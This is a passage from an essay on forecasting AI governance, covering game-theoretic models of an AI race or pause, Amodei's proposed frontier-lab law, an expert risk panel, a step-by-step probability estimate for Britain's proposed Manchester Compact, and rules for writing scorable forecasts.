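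Roussel and colleagues don't assume that states will cooperate just because both would gain, since they calculate what each state gains by cheating. But they assume a favorable kind of pause, one that removes all the risk and still lets one state win safely afterward. A ban with no end date would give neither state the prize. Roussel and colleagues also acknowledge that they leave out additional countries, repeated moves and domestic politics.

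Nobody can observe C, so almost any outcome fits the model, because if states race, they must have thought the cost was low. People can, however, check the claim that leaders increasingly see loss of control as costly. Roussel and colleagues support it with open letters, the Bletchley summit, new safety institutes, and a poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity. But the perceptions of a few people matter most. In September 2026 President Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Gold (2026) pointed out in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that this contrasted even with Xi Jinping's position.

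*Against racing to AGI* reaches a similar conclusion without a formal model. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the case for racing needs four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that it would let its owner dominate everyone else, that a country's security depends on who gets it, and that some rival is racing too. They argue that even a country that accepts all four should worry about racing, because it raises several risks of catastrophe, including a rival starting a war to avoid defeat.

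They concede that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but their argument depends mainly on their belief that a country can influence what its opponent does. Rendall and colleagues supply the latest evidence on China. The agreement among the three papers is weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be, because Dung worked on all of them and two of the seven researchers behind the moratorium model are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.

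### Amodei's proposed law

In November 2026 Amodei proposed five principles for a law on frontier labs. Labs would have to assess their models' risks, let outsiders test the models and accept evaluators on site. The government could block dangerous training runs, and the waiting period described earlier would slow AI's use in improving AI. The proposal would supply the missing judge, a public authority that could rule on violations and punish them. A law would also bind new American labs, unlike a pact among today's leading labs.

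He proposes that everyone wait more than four times as long as Anthropic waits on its own. The difference is a rough guide to how much a lab will give up before its rivals have to do the same.

Congress might not pass such a law, even if it would work. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 (Parekh 2026, *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*), but Trump can veto bills. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) found a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside Anthropic. Amodei also recognizes that political institutions are slow, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compared them to Treebeard, the Tolkien character who needs a whole day to say hello.

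A law can also be weaker than its text suggests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework under which CAISI, the American government's AI evaluator, would have to test frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a lab could go ahead if the tests weren't finished by a deadline. The rule's strength would therefore depend on whether CAISI had enough staff to finish the tests on time.

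Each of these five claims has a trigger, or at least a condition, and some evidence that would count against it:

| Claim | Trigger | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027: America and China race as AI automates research | AI that can do AI research | Such AI arrives and both governments hold back |
| Plan A: a verified deal can delay superintelligence to 2040 | Alarming incidents, number unstated | Inspectors cannot trace nearly all the chips |
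| Roussel and colleagues: self-interest can support a pause | Leaders consider loss of control costly enough | Leaders who say they expect catastrophe race against a rival who would pause |
| *Against racing to AGI*: restraint makes a rival less likely to race | None, applies now | A rival speeds up after America verifiably slows down |
| Amodei: a waiting period slows AI's self-improvement | A much stronger new model | Labs obey the law and progress is just as fast |

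### What an expert panel put numbers on

Forecasts about these matters also depend heavily on the wording of the question. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks over the next five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. On average, the panel gave a 16.6% chance that "competitive dynamics", a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems, would cause catastrophic harm by late 2030.

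"Catastrophic" here meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The financial threshold is much lower than the others. The damage Amodei feared from a swarm of AI agents would meet it even if nobody died, so the 16.6% is not an estimate of the chance of a million deaths.

The figure also assumes "business as usual", in which governments and companies add no new measures against AI risks. If a country passes a serious AI law in 2027, that condition no longer holds and nobody can properly score the forecast. In a second version of the question, which assumed that people take practical precautions, the panel put the chance for competitive dynamics between 5% and 10%. The experts therefore thought governance could prevent a good part of the harm, but they were not asked here how likely governments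 were to adopt the precautions, which is what a governance forecaster most needs to know.

### The Manchester Compact in four steps

Britain's plan for the G20, the group of large economies that includes America, China and Russia, shows how to fill that gap. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, offered in September to make Britain an "honest broker" for a global AI agreement (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November he named the agreement the Manchester Compact and set out four "guardrails" for it (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*): AI does what people want and they can step in when it goes wrong; developers tell governments and the public about risks and incidents; independent experts can check how developers manage the risks; and AI is a force for good.

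A claim that the Compact "will restrain AI development" can come true by the route Burnham has in mind only if four things happen. The probabilities below are illustrative, and each is conditional on the earlier steps.

1. **Adoption (0.7).** G20 leaders endorse the Compact, or a text with the same guardrails, by the end of 2027.
2. **Binding terms (0.3).** By the end of 2029, the members turn at least one guardrail into a legal duty for developers, including those in America and China.
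3. **Verification (0.4).** By the same date, people who don't work for the developers can inspect whether they comply.
4. **Changed behaviour (0.5).** By the same date, a leading lab delays, limits or cancels a model because of the Compact.

Multiplying them gives 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.042, or about 4%.

Adoption looks likely because the guardrails are broad and the G20 endorsed general AI principles in 2019. The main obstacle is the Trump administration. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that, ahead of the December 2026 G20 summit in Miami, the US was pressing members not to create any new bodies to oversee AI. The announced guardrails don't require a new body, so Trump might accept them, especially if Britain weakened them further.

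The 0.3 for binding terms is generous. The G20 cannot compel anyone, as Stan notes, and Burnham has not named any legal duties. Britain could set an example with its own law, which would apply to Google DeepMind in London, but it is putting international agreement first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Using 0.05 instead lowers the answer to 0.7%.

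Verification has better support, since it is one of the guardrails and Burnham has offered other countries the help of Britain's AI Security Institute. But the institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). So inspectors could confirm that a lab ran its tests but still not know whether the model was safe.

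The last step is hard to judge because labs sometimes slow down for reasons other than the Compact, as Anthropic did on the day Burnham spoke. A fair test would need the lab or an inspector to name the Compact as a reason for the slowdown.

The next table changes one probability at a time by 0.2 in each direction:

| Step | Starting value | Answer if 0.2 lower | Answer if 0.2 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
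| Adoption | 0.7 | 3.0% | 5.4% |
| Binding terms | 0.3 | 1.4% | 7.0% |
| Verification | 0.4 | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Changed behaviour | 0.5 | 2.5% | 5.9% |

A change of a given size in one step's probability affects the combined probability most when that step is the least likely, so forecasters should update more on news about binding terms than on news about which leaders will sign. Lowering all four probabilities by 0.2 gives a combined probability of 0.3%, and raising them all by 0.2 gives 19%. Reasonable people could differ by a factor of about sixty without disagreeing greatly about any single step.

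Multiplying the probabilities of each step has its own weakness, because a long chain makes almost anything look improbable. Some forecasters also forget that the steps are linked. Governments frightened enough to accept binding terms would probably accept inspectors too, so the third probability should be higher than if that step were considered alone.

The same result could also come about in other ways. The chance that leaders adopt a text without binding terms is 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. If such a text has a 5% chance of changing a lab's behaviour, that adds about 2.5 percentage points. The chance that they adopt a binding text without verification is 12.6%, and if one in five such texts changes a lab's behaviour, that adds another 2.5 points. The total is about 9%, more than double the original estimate.

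Even 9% is far below the 70% for adoption. If leaders sign the Compact in November 2027, many people will call it a success, and diplomatically it will be one. But Burnham has set himself a harder standard. Reuters' *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports him saying that waiting for that summit would be too slow.

### What Kokotajlo did differently in 2021

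Some long-range forecasts have done much better than those about cooperation. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like". Collier (2026) went through the essay with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* and called his predictions "frighteningly accurate".

He expected excitement about chatbots to build through 2023, with training runs costing over $100 million and enough revenue to pay for them. He also expected that by 2025 developers would focus less on making models bigger and more on letting them work for longer before answering, in structures he called "bureaucracies", which people now call agent frameworks. He predicted that a fight between America and China over chips would begin in 2024, but it began in 2022.

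He wrote a history of the future one year at a time, with each year building on the one before. He looked at what the technology could already do, asked what the obvious next step was, and extended existing trends in model size. A whole story is much less likely to be true than a single claim, as he told Collier, but writing one exposes plot holes. He also admitted he was lucky with some of the exact years.

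The OpenAI Charter would have been better if someone had tried to write out what the lab would do in 2019, 2020 and 2021. The writer would have had to explain who was paying for OpenAI's computers and how a lab with investors and customers came to stop competing with another project.

Kokotajlo's misses are just as useful. He expected the chip shortage to ease by 2024, but it got worse. He expected a flood of AI propaganda and thought Americans of different politics would end up using entirely separate technology, but neither happened on anything like that scale. In 2021 many technology companies were openly on the left and moderated political speech. He assumed this would continue, but it became unfashionable and some of the companies switched sides. He also imagined AI assistants that would play video games with people, and later realised that this would be expensive and earn little. He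 said he should have done "more napkin math about the business side".

Kokotajlo did best when he extended technical trends, and worse when he predicted what companies and political groups would want. That is discouraging for governance forecasts, which are mostly about what those groups want. The evidence is also less rigorous than a Brier score, because Kokotajlo helped grade his own work and said that some of his predictions weren't quantitative enough to judge. The choice of grader can matter a lot, as it did for Kurzweil.

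### What has changed since 2017

At least three conditions have changed since 2017, so a forecaster can't simply assume that the failures of that year apply today.

The danger is now more public. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to both European regulators and the public, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Burnham cited a cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions and said AI tools had probably helped with it, though the investigation was still under way. In the terms of Roussel and colleagues, events like these can make losing control look worse to leaders, but some leaders will instead conclude that their country needs stronger AI to defend itself.

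Governments can also do more than in 2017, when none of them had an institute for testing frontier models. Britain's latest budget adds £500 million for testing, cyber defences and the protection of public services. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that countries should build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to halt dangerous AI development, before they agree on whether to use it. They want an eventual halt, but the argument for building the switch doesn't depend on wanting one. A government that already has inspectors and knows where the chips are can act within weeks of a crisis, rather than the years it would need if it started from nothing.

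Finally, fewer firms can afford to compete at the frontier. OpenAI's yearly spending on computing has grown more than a thousandfold since 2017. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs, which are easier to convene than fifty would be. Plan A relies on a similar bottleneck in chipmaking.

This last change may not last. Chips and training methods improve every year, so a model that needs a giant data centre today may later need only a university's computers, and Astral Codex Ten points out that a verified deal would then become impossible. Distillation already helps followers catch up cheaply. A forecaster who counts on there being only five labs in 2030 is repeating the earlier mistake of underestimating newcomers.

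These changes justify higher odds of incident reporting, shared tests and inspections than anyone should have given in 2017, but only slightly higher odds of a binding limit on what labs may build. Such a limit would still require the leaders to give up something they badly want.

### Rules for a forecast that can be scored

1. Name an actor and an action. "Labs will cooperate" can mean anything, but "two labs will delay a release at each other's request" can't.
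2. Ask what the action costs the actor, and who would pay for it. Give lower odds to expensive actions, whatever the actor has promised.
3. Give a deadline and a probability.
4. Say who will judge the result and from which documents.
5. Define the group so that newcomers count, for example "the five developers with the best models at the time".
6. Start from how often similar things have happened, including failed attempts, or from no change at all. Then write down the reasons for moving away from that.
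7. Split a large claim into steps, and add the other routes to the same result.
8. If the forecast has a condition, say what happens to the score if the condition isn't met.
9. State in advance which excuses won't count. Someone who predicts cooperation "once the danger is clear" should name the event that makes it clear.
10. Publish several forecasts together, on cheap and expensive steps, and score them all.

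Under these rules, the claim that the Manchester Compact will restrain AI development might become: "By 31 December 2029, at least one developer with a model in the top five of a named public ranking will have delayed, limited or cancelled a model and cited the Manchester Compact as a reason, according to the developer's own statement or an official inspector's report. This forecast counts as false if the G20 has not adopted the Compact by the end of 2027. Its probability is 9%."
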